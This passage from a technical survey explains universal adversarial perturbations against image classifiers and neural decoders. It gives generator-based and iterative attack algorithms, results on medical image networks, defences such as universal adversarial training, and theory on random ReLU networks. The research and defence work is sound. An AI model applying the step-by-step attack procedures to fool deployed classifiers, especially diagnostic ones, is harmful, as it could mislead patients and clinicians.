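The fixed vector worked well anyway. In one test, a neural decoder called CrossMPT decoded a standard 49-bit error-correcting code at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 decibels. The 2-norm of the perturbations was a thousandth of the signal's.

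| Perturbation | Signals per decoding failure |
|---|---|
| none | 50,000 |
| random | 9,800 |
| universal, by repeated gradient steps | 640 |
| universal, by principal component | 340 |
| PGD, separate for each signal | 26 |

The principal component did more damage than repeated gradient steps in all 24 combinations of decoder, code and noise level. Individual figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports one result for the universal gradient attack as 200 in one table and 800 in another.

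Lei and colleagues also prove that the error in the direction computed from N signals shrinks as 1/√N, provided the largest eigenvalue is clearly separated from the second. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his coauthors gave a similar reason for needing few images, but the guarantee from Lei and colleagues is conservative. For a code of 121 bits, it requires about 29,000 signals, even with the most favourable eigenvalues, to ensure with 95% confidence that the direction is within about 6 degrees of the true one.

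Gradient PCA is the singular-vector method with the loss treated as the layer and the 2-norm used both to limit the perturbation and to measure the response. It is also almost the same as the 2016 calculation on boundary normals, because the singular directions of N are the eigenvectors of NNᵀ, which sums outer products of normals where gradient PCA sums outer products of gradients. Of these methods, only the average Hessian uses second derivatives.

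### Directions that carry the classes

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked what a network uses these directions for. They repeated the average-Hessian calculation for each class, using images from other classes that they had pushed to that class's boundary. They then moved images along the most curved directions and recorded the logits.

For a Network in Network model trained on CIFAR-10, one such direction is a faint diamond pattern associated with the class "frog". Adding the pattern to a photograph of a deer makes the network label the deer a frog, and so does subtracting it. Along this direction, the frog logit is often roughly symmetrical about some point and rises steadily on both sides of it. Along negatively curved directions, the logit falls on both sides, and the network labels frogs as something else. Moving an image along the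 flattest directions barely changes the network's output.

The curves for different photographs have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in height. Jetley and colleagues express this as

F(x) ≈ G(s) + H(the rest of x)

where F is the class's logit and s is the image's component along the direction. A linear classifier has this form with G(s) equal to a constant times s, which gives the constant shift. In the deep networks G is curved, so the effect of adding v depends on the image's own component along v, but hardly on anything else in the photograph.

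This explains dominant labels without requiring linearity, since a direction tied to one class sends most images into that class.

Jetley and colleagues tested whether the networks also rely on these directions for ordinary images. They projected images onto small subspaces, discarding everything else, and measured the networks' accuracy. In many cases a fairly small number of the most curved directions per class preserved most of the accuracy, while the same number of the flattest directions did not. DeepFool, FGSM and universal perturbations all lie largely in the same curved subspaces. The singular directions of a stack of DeepFool perturbations gave the same pattern and can be computed without second derivatives, so the researchers used them for ImageNet.

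Accuracy on training and test images was nearly identical along the most curved directions, and the two diverged only along less important ones. Networks are therefore vulnerable along directions that generalise well, which counts against Tanay and Griffin's conjecture that overfitting is to blame. (Later researchers would call such patterns non-robust features.)

It also suggests that a defence cannot simply discard the vulnerable directions. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking images and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail, before passing them to AlexNet. They used 2,000 ImageNet test images and DeepFool perturbations made for the network without this step. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images and the fooling rates for perturbations at their original length and at two, five and ten times that length.

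| Shrunk to | Accuracy | Original length | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking to 200 pixels seems to block two thirds of the attacks and lowers accuracy by two points, but these attacks use minimal perturbations, which fail if they lose even a small part of their effect. Nearly all the attacks succeed again when the perturbations are ten times as long, which is still only about 2% of the image's norm. Shrinking further lowers accuracy by almost ten points, and 88% of the enlarged perturbations still fool the network. An attacker who knew about the resizing could also compute new perturbations within the remaining directions, and Jetley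 and colleagues report that these are as effective as before.

They conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy. Their experiments support this for networks that are already trained. A network trained from the start to resist perturbations might learn to use other directions.

### Slope and curvature along the same direction

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their theorem on curved boundaries as contradicting explanations based on linearity. They argue that large curvature makes classifiers vulnerable to universal perturbations. The disagreement is partly real and partly a result of looking at different distances.

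The symmetrical curves make this easier to see. Suppose the frog logit is s² plus a constant, and two deer images are at s = 1 and s = −1. Each is classified as a frog if this logit rises by 3. The slope is 2 at the first image and −2 at the second, so the gradients point in opposite directions. The linear approximation gives the right direction for both images, since a step of +1 is enough for the first and −1 for the second. A step of +1 fails on the second image because it lowers s² from 1 to 0. But a step of +3 works on both, taking them to s = 4 and s = 2, where s² is 16 and 4. For the second image, the linear approximation predicts that this step lowers the logit by 6, but the logit actually rises by 3.

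In this example, the linear explanation accounts for the single-image perturbations, and curvature accounts for the universal one. This would also explain why a universal perturbation has to be longer, and why a perturbation made for one image rarely fools a network on others. A linear approximation can work well over the length of a DeepFool perturbation but fail well short of the length of a universal one.

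The example also shows why gradient-based and curvature-based methods find the same directions. The two gradients average to zero, but their squares add up, so gradient PCA selects this direction. The second derivative is 2 at both images, so the average Hessian selects it too. Finding a universal perturbation from gradients at many images therefore does not prove that the network is linear between those images.

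The real conflict is over the sign of the perturbation. In a linear classifier, v and −v favour different classes, but in the networks that Jetley and colleagues examined, adding either one often moves images into the same class. They suggest that networks trained on photographs learn to ignore contrast, because a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. Networks trained on MNIST, whose digits all have the same contrast, may not have this symmetry. A linear model fits those networks better, and most of the evidence for the linear explanation in 2014 came from MNIST.

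Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that the ease of an attack depends on the distance to the boundary, not its shape, and that curved boundaries are not generally easier to attack than flat ones. In trained networks, however, they report that curvature and vulnerability are correlated, and that many images share a few strongly curved directions that attackers can exploit.

Curvature also has to be defined carefully for ReLU networks, because it is zero inside each linear piece and undefined at the edges between pieces. Jetley and colleagues point out that they and their predecessors estimate it from the difference between gradients a short distance apart, which amounts to replacing the network with a smooth approximation. A network can therefore be exactly linear very close to an image but strongly curved over the length of a universal perturbation.

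## Universal perturbations aimed at a chosen class, 2017–2021

The 2016 algorithm accepts any change of label, so the attacker cannot choose which dominant labels the images end up with. From 2017, researchers looked for universal perturbations that target a class t chosen by the attacker. Such a perturbation v must stay within the budget and make the classifier assign t to x + v for most images x. Its targeted success rate is the share of images that the classifier assigns to t once v is added.

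Forcing a chosen class is harder than just changing the label because only one class counts as success. Suppose a linear classifier's top logit for a photograph leads the runner-up by 2 and the class "golf ball" by 15. Adding v shifts each logit by a fixed amount. An untargeted attack only has to close the gap of 2, while an attack targeting "golf ball" has to close the gap of 15 and also raise that class above every class in between.

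Unlike the fooling rate, the targeted success rate includes images that already had the label t and kept it. It is therefore above zero even without a perturbation, at about 0.1% for a typical ImageNet class and 50% for a balanced problem with two classes. The targeted success rate can reach 100% even in a linear classifier, where the fooling rate cannot reach 100%.

### Generator networks

Two groups published targeted universal perturbations for ImageNet classifiers within 12 hours of each other, and both used generators, networks trained to produce the perturbation. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, fed their generator a fixed pattern of random pixel values. They scaled its output to the budget, added it to a batch of photographs and ran the result through the classifier under attack. Backpropagation then carried the gradient of the loss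 through the classifier, whose weights stayed fixed, into the generator's weights. For a target class t, the loss is

log( −log p_t(x + v) )

where p_t is the probability the classifier gives to t. The inner part is the ordinary cross-entropy. The outer logarithm flattens it where the target is very improbable. If p_t falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, the cross-entropy doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, but this loss rises by only 0.7.

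Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators that take a photograph as input and produce a perturbation specific to it. Their results on Inception v3, all with a max-norm budget of 10 brightness steps, allow a rare direct comparison of the four kinds of attack. The targeted figures are averages over ten randomly chosen classes.

| | Any other label | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbation for each image | 98.3% | 89.1% |
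| One perturbation for all images | 82.7% | 52.0% |

Requiring a chosen class lowers the success rate by 9 points when each image has its own perturbation, and requiring a single perturbation for all images lowers it by 16 points when any wrong label will do. Imposing both requirements lowers it by 46 points, much more than the sum of the separate drops. The targeted success rate also varies by class, and reached 74.1% for "soccer ball". The perturbations contain patterns that resemble the target class.

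Targeted universal perturbations can also be made without a generator. Poursaeed and colleagues compared their generator with an earlier algorithm by Metzen and colleagues, which adds up perturbations for single images. They tested both on semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, using the same network and the same target map of labels. With a budget of 10, the network gave the target label to 92.1% of pixels using the generator and 91.0% using the earlier algorithm. With a budget of 5, the figures were 79.5% and 80.3%.

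Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, drew a new input of 100 random numbers each time, so that one trained generator could produce many perturbations. Their targeted loss is

max( max over j ≠ t of log p_j − log p_t, −κ ) + α·‖v‖

The first term is the log-probability of the most likely other class minus that of the target. This equals the difference between their logits, which the perturbation still has to overcome. With p_t = 0.1 and the most likely other class at 0.6, the term is log 6 ≈ 1.8. Hayes and Danezis set κ to zero, so an image that has reached the target adds nothing to the term and the generator's training focuses on the others. The last term keeps the perturbation small.

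They generated perturbations from 40,000 ImageNet validation images for three randomly chosen targets, golf ball, broccoli and stone wall. With a max-norm budget equivalent to 10 brightness steps, success ranged from 44.7% for stone wall on VGG-19 to 73.4% for golf ball on ResNet-152. (The captions call these figures error rates, but Hayes and Danezis define success in their targeted experiments as the share of images that receive the chosen label.)

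On CIFAR-10, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve as they enlarged the perturbation. They attribute this to differences in the classifier's confidence across images. For some images, the target was almost as probable as the predicted class, while for others it was three or four orders of magnitude less probable. A linear classifier would give the same kind of curve. If v reduces the gap between the predicted class's score and the target's by the same amount on every image, the success rate is the share of images whose gap is smaller than that reduction. As v grows, this share rises slowly at first, steeply where most of the gaps lie, and then slowly again.

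### Hirano and Takemoto's algorithm

Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, dispensed with the generator and adapted the 2016 algorithm. The attacker supplies a set of images, a target class t, a step size ε, a budget ξ and a maximum number of passes. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It sets v = 0.
2. It visits the images in random order. If the classifier already labels x + v as t, it moves on to the next image.
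3. Otherwise it computes a targeted step r from the gradient at x + v. For the max norm this is r = −ε·sign(∇J(x + v, t)), the single-image step towards a target class. For the 2-norm it is r = −ε·∇J / ‖∇J‖.
4. It classifies x + v + r. If the label is t, it replaces v with v + r and projects the result back to the budget. If not, it discards r and leaves v alone.
5. After each pass it measures the success rate on the whole set. It stops if the rate is 100% or if it has used up its passes.

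The algorithm computes the gradient at the perturbed image, so each step accounts for the current v. The 2016 algorithm has no acceptance test like the one in step 4 because DeepFool continues until the label changes, whereas a single step of fixed size may not reach the target class. The test comes before the projection, so an accepted step can still fail to move its own image into the target class after the projection shrinks v.

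A two-pixel example shows how these rules interact. The classifier assigns the target class when g = x₁ − x₂ is positive. Image A is (0.4, 0.5), so its score g is −0.1, and image B is (0.2, 0.5), so its score is −0.3. With the max norm and ε = 0.1, every step is (0.1, −0.1), which raises g by 0.2. The table shows one pass through the images in each order, with a budget of 0.2.

| Order | Image | v on arrival | g(x + v) | g(x + v + r) | Outcome |
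|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A | (0, 0) | −0.1 | 0.1 | accepted, v = (0.1, −0.1) |
| | B | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | 0.1 | accepted, v = (0.2, −0.2) |
| B, then A | B | (0, 0) | −0.3 | −0.1 | rejected, v = (0, 0) |
| | A | (0, 0) | −0.1 | 0.1 | accepted, v = (0.1, −0.1) |

When A comes first, both images reach the target, with final scores of 0.3 and 0.1. With a budget of 0.1 instead, the algorithm accepts the step for B but then projects v from (0.2, −0.2) back to (0.1, −0.1). B's score returns to −0.1, so only A reaches the target, and further passes change nothing.

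When B comes first, its step is in the right direction but too short, so the algorithm discards it. After one pass, only A is in the target class. A second pass would fix this, because v has by then moved B close enough for its step to succeed. But if the set contained only B, the algorithm would reject the same step on every pass and v would stay at zero, even though two such steps would reach the target within the budget. The algorithm therefore needs some images within one step of the target to get started. A longer step helps with this but makes later corrections coarser.

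### Results on photographs

Hirano and Takemoto limited the 2-norm of the perturbation to a percentage of the average 2-norm of an image. On CIFAR-10, they made at most ten passes over 10,000 training images to attack VGG-20 and ResNet-20, two networks with about 91% accuracy. At a limit of 5%, a root-mean-square change of less than 7 brightness steps per pixel value, the networks assigned more than 80% of perturbed images to the target class, whichever of the ten classes they chose as the target. Above 10%, the success rate was close to 100%.

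On ImageNet, they made at most five passes over 40,000 validation images and targeted the same three classes as Hayes and Danezis. The table gives the targeted success rates on the other 10,000 validation images. The budgets of 6% and 8% correspond to 2-norms of 3,000 and 4,000.

| Target | Network | 6% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | VGG-16 | 57.6% | 80.6% |
| | VGG-19 | 55.2% | 80.1% |
| | ResNet-50 | 66.5% | 89.8% |
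| Broccoli | VGG-16 | 29.0% | 59.5% |
| | VGG-19 | 30.5% | 59.4% |
| | ResNet-50 | 46.6% | 73.9% |
| Stone wall | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 74.5% |
| | VGG-19 | 48.1% | 72.9% |
| | ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 91.3% |

Random perturbations of the same size sent less than 1% of images into the target class in every case, so direction accounts for nearly all of the effect. The success rate was at most 1.2 percentage points higher on the images used to compute the perturbation than on new images. Enlarging the perturbation by a third roughly doubled the success rate for the target class broccoli on the VGG networks, as expected on the steep part of an S-shaped curve of success rate against perturbation size.

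Hirano and Takemoto say the perturbations are almost imperceptible, though partly visible on whitish images, and reflect the shape of the target object. They attribute the lower rates on ImageNet mainly to the number of classes. The target class must outscore 999 other classes on ImageNet, compared with nine on CIFAR-10.

### Medical images

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, applied the method to networks for three diagnostic tasks: sorting photographs of skin lesions into seven classes, retinal scans into four, and chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia". They report success rates above 80% for targeted attacks with almost imperceptible perturbations.

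These rates include images that the networks assign to the target class even without a perturbation. The networks already label about 65% of the skin images as ordinary moles and about 10% as melanoma. If no image leaves the target class, a rate of 80% for the mole class means that the perturbation moved 15 of the remaining 35 images in every hundred into that class, or 43%. The same rate for melanoma means that it moved 70 of the remaining 90, or 78%.

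Their untargeted results on chest X-rays bear on the linear explanation. The test set was balanced, so a single perturbation could change at most about half of the labels given by a linear two-class classifier. The perturbations for VGG-16 and VGG-19 reached this limit, with fooling rates of 49.8% and 49.3%, because they pushed nearly all images into a single class. But one perturbation for Inception v3, with a 2-norm only 4% of the average image's, changed 81.7% of the labels. Even if it moved every image in one class, it must also have moved about 60% of those in the other. The same vector therefore raised the pneumonia score relative to the normal score on many healthy lungs and lowered it on many diseased ones. In a linear classifier it would shift the logits by the same amount on every image, so this network is not close to linear between one X-ray and another.

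Hirano and colleagues also retrained the networks on ten universal perturbations at a time, the procedure that had brought little improvement in 2016. The retraining increased robustness in very few cases.

### Gradient steps on a shared perturbation

The acceptance test and the dependence on order both come from handling one image at a time. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this by moving a shared perturbation along the average gradient of a batch. Their attack is untargeted, but the same change of label and sign that turns FGSM into a targeted attack also works here:

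v ← Π( v − α·sign(average of ∇J(x + v, t) over a batch) )

In the two-pixel example, both images have gradients that point the same way, so two steps of 0.1 take v to (0.2, −0.2) in either order, or with B as the only image. A step counts even if no image reaches the target. Batches can also stall when gradients point in opposite directions and cancel, as they did for the two deer images on either side of a curved logit's minimum.

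The
 strength of the attack depends heavily on how the attacker uses the average gradient. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 95.2%. They first tried plain gradient steps, which lowered its accuracy on test images to 42.6%. Adding momentum, taking the sign of the gradient or using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel, lowered it to between 13% and 14%. These stronger perturbations had clear geometric and checkerboard patterns, while the one from plain steps looked like noise.

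Cheap universal perturbations made it practical to train against them. Shafahi and colleagues train the weights w to solve

min over w of max over v of (1/N)·Σᵢ J(w, xᵢ + v)

Ordinary adversarial training takes the maximum inside the sum, so each image has its own worst perturbation. The maximum of an average cannot exceed the average of the maxima, so a network that resists perturbations made for single images also resists universal ones of the same size.

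Updating v after every training step doubles the training time, but a "low-cost" variant takes about as long as ordinary training because it computes the gradients for both w and v in the same backward pass. The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations limited to a max-norm of eight brightness steps.

| Training | Unaltered images | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
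| FGSM on each image | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD on each image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |

PGD training protects almost as well as universal training, but it takes about four times as much computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered images more. The variant that uses less computation loses more protection on ImageNet. AlexNet's accuracy under attack was 28.3% with this variant, compared with 42.0% with the full method.

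Shafahi and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, but their results imply an upper bound on the success rate of such an attack. If no universal perturbation within the budget brings accuracy below 91.8%, at most 8.2% of images can be misclassified. Another 10% of images truly belong to the target class, so the targeted success rate cannot exceed about 18%. This bound assumes that their attack finds close to the worst perturbation.

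Training in separate rounds works less well. Hayes and Danezis trained a generator against VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, retrained VGG-19 on the resulting untargeted examples, and repeated this for 20 rounds. Each retrained network classified nearly all of the old examples correctly, but a new generator then fooled it. The attack's success fell by only 25% between the first round and the last.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information*, instead train on targeted universal perturbations, which they build from a very small set of images near the boundary of the target class. They report better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against universal perturbations and against PGD and other attacks on single images. That is a stronger claim than Shafahi and colleagues could make, since their universally trained network was only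 17% accurate against PGD. The claim needs to be tested with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

### Images as background noise

A universal perturbation depends little on the images used to compute it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, wanted a perturbation that would affect only images from certain classes. When they computed one using images from just five of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, accuracy fell by 63 points on those five and by 54 points on the other 95. To protect the other classes, they had to fill half of every batch with images from them and add a loss term that preserved their labels. Accuracy then fell by only 17 points on the other classes, but it also fell less on the five chosen classes, by 49 points.

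Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tried to measure how much the image and the perturbation each contribute to a network's response. They fed the network an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two separately, and recorded all 1,000 logits for each. They computed the correlation between the logits for the sum and those for each part. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of logits rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The part with the higher correlation contributes more to the response.

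They first tested this measure by adding 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs and feeding the sums to VGG-19. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, the photograph with the matching label was also the one whose logits correlated more strongly with those of the sum. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range to a photograph, the logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean photograph.

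When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the logits for the perturbed image correlated more strongly with those for the perturbation alone than with those for the photograph, where the correlation was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation showed the same pattern less strongly. The logits for perturbations that PGD computed for that one photograph correlated only weakly with those for the perturbed image, even when the label changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own, to which images behave like noise, whereas a perturbation made for one image forms features only in combination with that image. Their main analysis uses one photograph and one target class, with further cases in a supplement.

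This dominance is compatible with a linear network. In a linear classifier without added constants, the logits for the sum of two inputs are the sum of their logits. If the two sets of logits are uncorrelated and one has three times the spread of the other, their correlations with the summed logits are 0.95 and 0.32. When the two sets are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations add up to 1, which gives a rough test of linearity. For the pairs of photographs, the reported means and standard deviations imply that the squares add up to about 0.68 on average where the combined image took the label of one photograph, and 0.56 where it did not. VGG-19 is therefore far from additive for two whole photographs, but it may respond differently to a photograph and a faint perturbation.

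### Attacks without the original training data

If images are only background noise, an attacker should be able to use almost any images. Zhang and colleagues tested this with photographs from COCO and VOC, two collections for object detection, and from Places365, a collection of scenes. They start from v = 0 and, for 1,000 rounds, draw 32 images, average the gradients and update v with Adam. After each update they rescale v so that its max norm is exactly 10 brightness steps. The loss for each image is

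max( max over j ≠ t of z_j − z_t, −κ )

where z_j is the logit of class j. This is the same comparison that Hayes and Danezis make, but Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient only through z_t. The rival's logit decides when to stop pushing, and the attack makes no attempt to lower it, because the strongest rival differs from image to image. They say this version generally works best. It did have the highest targeted success rate on VGG-16, 82.8% compared with 80.3% when the gradient also passed through the rival. But the version with both gradients was ahead on three of the five networks, by 8 points on AlexNet.

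The choice of images made almost no difference. For GoogLeNet, the targeted success rate on ImageNet test images, averaged over eight target classes, was 59.9% with ImageNet training images, 59.8% with COCO, 58.9% with VOC and 60.0% with Places365.

A linear classifier would behave the same way, because its gradient of z_t is the weight vector of t at every input. But for a linear classifier, blank images would work as well as photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that plain white images and Gaussian noise gave worse results, so the network's gradient depends on the input. Ordinary photographs apparently have enough in common for one collection to replace another.

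Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used everyday photographs to attack the networks for skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Developers had trained these networks on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on medical images, a common practice. Most targeted perturbations computed in a single pass over 100,000 photographs succeeded on more than 90% of medical images. But on one of the three networks, perturbations aimed at melanoma succeeded on only about 10%, no better than random ones. Perturbations aimed at pneumonia reached 60% to 80%, compared with about 100% for those computed from X-rays.

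Photographs worked less well as a substitute for chest X-rays in the untargeted attack. Perturbations computed from photographs made the network classify nearly every image as "normal", for a fooling rate of about 50%, while those computed from X-rays changed classifications in both directions. It seems that an attacker can use unrelated images to find a perturbation that pushes inputs towards one class, but needs real X-rays to exploit differences in how the network responds to each one. Training the network from random weights instead of ImageNet weights made the photographs less effective but did not remove the vulnerability.

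As with single-image attacks on ImageNet, target classes rarely carry over between networks. Zhang and colleagues tested their sea lion perturbations, computed from COCO, on other networks. The perturbation for VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 83.0% of images, but VGG-19 classified only 13.7% as sea lions. With the perturbation for VGG-19, VGG-16 classified 44.5% as sea lions. Between networks from different families, this rate was never above 2%, although the perturbations still fooled the networks on 35% to 60% of images. So the features in a universal perturbation may look like a sea lion to a person and be classified as one by one network, but not by another trained on the same classes. This is further evidence against the idea that all networks come to resemble the same linear classifier.

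### Data, cost and success compared

Published success rates do not clearly rank these methods, because researchers rarely attacked the same network with the same targets and budget. The most closely matched experiments are those of Hayes and Danezis and those of Hirano and Takemoto. Both pairs split the ImageNet validation set into 40,000 images for the attack and 10,000 for the test. Their targeted success rates on VGG-19 are as follows.

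| Target | Generator, max norm 10 | Iterative, 2-norm 3,000 | Iterative, 2-norm 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 51.4% | 55.2% | 80.1% |
| Broccoli | 48.0% | 30.5% | 59.4% |
| Stone wall | 44.7% | 48.1% | 72.9% |

The simpler algorithm does much better in the last column, but it also has a larger budget there. The max-norm limit of 10 keeps the 2-norm to about 3,900 at most, so a 2-norm budget of 4,000 allows every perturbation within that limit, as well as larger changes where they have the most effect. With a 2-norm of 3,000, the iterative method is slightly ahead on two targets and well behind on the third.

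Zhang and colleagues used the same max-norm budget as the generators. On VGG-19 they averaged 68.8% with images from VOC, compared with 48.0% for Hayes and Danezis. Their eight target classes were different, but results varied between classes with a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the choice of targets probably does not explain the whole gap. On Inception v3 they present their 53.4% as an improvement on the 52.0% of Poursaeed and colleagues. That difference is too small to mean much when the target classes differ, and Hayes and Danezis averaged 59.5% over their three target classes. It is more notable that Zhang and colleagues came so close without any ImageNet images.

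The methods also differ in how many gradients they compute. Hayes and Danezis trained each generator for 150 passes over 40,000 images, or six million gradient computations for one target. Hirano and Takemoto needed at most 200,000, and Zhang and colleagues 32,000. These counts don't measure running time, because a graphics processor can handle a batch of 32 images in parallel, while Hirano and Takemoto's algorithm has to finish one image before it can start on the next. A trained generator can also produce more perturbations with almost no further computation, while the other methods would have to start again for each one. Hirano and Takemoto expected their method to need less computation than a generator but left the comparison to future work.

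## Proofs and rival explanations, 2019–2026

Trained networks are often close to linear under small perturbations, but measuring this does not show that linearity makes them vulnerable. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups proved the connection for networks with random weights. The linear explanation also leaves open why a trained network responds strongly to patterns that mean nothing to a person. Other researchers looked for the answer in the training images and in the way networks store information.

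### One gradient step in a random network

Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that gradient descent finds adversarial examples in ReLU networks with random weights, as long as each layer is much narrower than the one before. They conjectured that this limit on width was unnecessary. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed most of it for networks with one hidden layer and showed that a single step is enough. Their networks compute

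f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ·ψ(w_ℓ·x)

and label x by the sign of f. Each of the k hidden units has a weight vector w_ℓ with a random direction and a length of about 1, and a coin toss sets a_ℓ to +1 or −1. The activation function ψ can be the ReLU or a smooth curve. The image x has d entries with a typical size of 1, so its 2-norm is √d, or 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

The argument compares the size of the output with the size of the gradient. With ReLUs, the inputs w_ℓ·x to the hidden units are spread like a standard normal variable. The random signs make most of the k contributions cancel, so their sum grows only as √k, and dividing it by √k leaves a typical output of about 0.7. The gradient is

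∇f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ·w_ℓ, summed over the active units

About half of the units are active, and their vectors also have random signs, so the gradient's length is also about 0.7. If f were linear, a step of length 1 along the gradient, about 0.25% of the image's length, would bring a typical output to zero, and a slightly longer step would change the label.

In this network f(x) equals the dot product of x and ∇f(x), so an image aligned with its gradient would give an output of about 388 × 0.7 ≈ 270. A typical image gives only 0.7 because it is nearly orthogonal to the gradient. Tanay and Griffin's objection that w·x can grow as fast as a perturbation's effect does not apply to random weights, because the perturbation is aligned with the weights and the image is not.

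The gradient also has to stay nearly constant over the step. A step of length 1 changes each hidden unit's input by about 1/√d, since w_ℓ points in a direction unrelated to the step. A ReLU's slope changes only when its input crosses zero, which happens for about one unit in 1,200 when d = 150,528. The gradient then changes by about 0.03, or 4% of its length. This estimate assumes the step is chosen independently of the weights, but a step along the gradient depends on them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore prove a bound that covers every short perturbation at once. For ReLUs, their proof requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many.

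Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. They also showed that some limit on depth is necessary, because a network whose number of layers grows as a power of d may compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. The theorem applies only to enormous networks. Its proof assumes that every layer, including the input, has at least (C·ℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. For one hidden layer and a 224-by-224 colour image, the required width is more than 10²⁵⁰ units even if C is 1. Experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, which supported the multi-layer conjecture, are better evidence for networks of practical size.

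Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any continuous activation function. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the image. The first layer's weights W affect which units are active at x only through the inputs Wx, which are independent of how W acts at right angles to x. The proof can therefore treat that part of W as freshly drawn, and this shows that the gradient consists of a tiny component along x and a much larger one in a random direction.

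Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as theoretical support for the 2014 hypothesis. The theorems support it strongly for untrained networks, but training changes the conditions the proofs rely on, because it aligns the weights with patterns in the images and may make the function less linear. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. A random network also has no correct labels, so an adversarial example in this setting is a nearby input for which the network's output has the opposite sign.

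Other theorems explain adversarial examples by the geometry of the inputs. Suppose the d entries of x are independent standard normal variables, and a classifier labels x by the sign of its first entry. Half of all inputs then lie within 0.67 of the boundary, although their length is about √d. The isoperimetry of this distribution implies that any classifier that gives each label a substantial share of the inputs cannot keep most of them far from its boundary. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers, but Montanari and Wu note that it does not explain why one gradient step finds the adversarial example. It also depends on how the inputs are distributed, and photographs do not follow a normal distribution.

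### Universality and transfer before training

Bubeck and colleagues remark that their ReLU proof would also work with a step along Σ a_ℓ·w_ℓ, which does not depend on the image. The reason is that a ReLU is half linear, since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The network is therefore the sum of a linear function, with the fixed weight vector

u = (1/(2√k)) · Σ a_ℓ·w_ℓ

and a function that gives x and −x the same value. A step along u changes the output about 70% as fast as a step along the gradient, so it has to be only about 1.4 times as long.

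Adding a vector of length 3 along u, less than 1% of the image's length, would make the output positive for about 97% of the images that had a negative one. Nearly all the positive images would stay positive, so about half of the labels would change in total, as with a fixed perturbation of a linear two-class classifier. CaffeNet's universal perturbation was much longer relative to those for single images, so in this respect a random ReLU network is closer to linear than the trained CaffeNet.

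A network can be nearly linear around each image without the images sharing an adversarial direction. Suppose the hidden units compute |t| instead of max(0, t). Montanari and Wu's theorem still applies, so single gradient steps still change the label. But the units' slopes are now +1 or −1, and for two images at right angles, the slopes match in only about half of the units. The gradients at these images are then almost at right angles too, whereas with ReLUs their cosine would be about 0.5. The linear explanation can therefore hold at every image even when there is no universal perturbation, because a universal perturbation also requires the slopes at different images to have something in common.

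Random weights also cannot explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks with independently drawn weights have unrelated gradients, so a perturbation made for one affects the other no more than noise does. Transfer between trained networks must therefore come from something they acquired in training.

### What fitting the examples adds

In 2022, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir studied trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Montanari and Wu report that the three assume that training by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, ends with a network that classifies every training example correctly. They prove that this network is vulnerable if there are at most √d training examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. The limit is about 388 examples for 224-by-224 colour images and 28 for MNIST, whose training set is far larger.

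A linear classifier shows how fitting a few examples can create a vulnerable direction. Suppose n training images all have length √d and are at right angles to one another, with labels yⱼ of +1 or −1. The shortest weight vector that gives every image a score equal to its label is

w = (1/d) · Σ yⱼ·xⱼ

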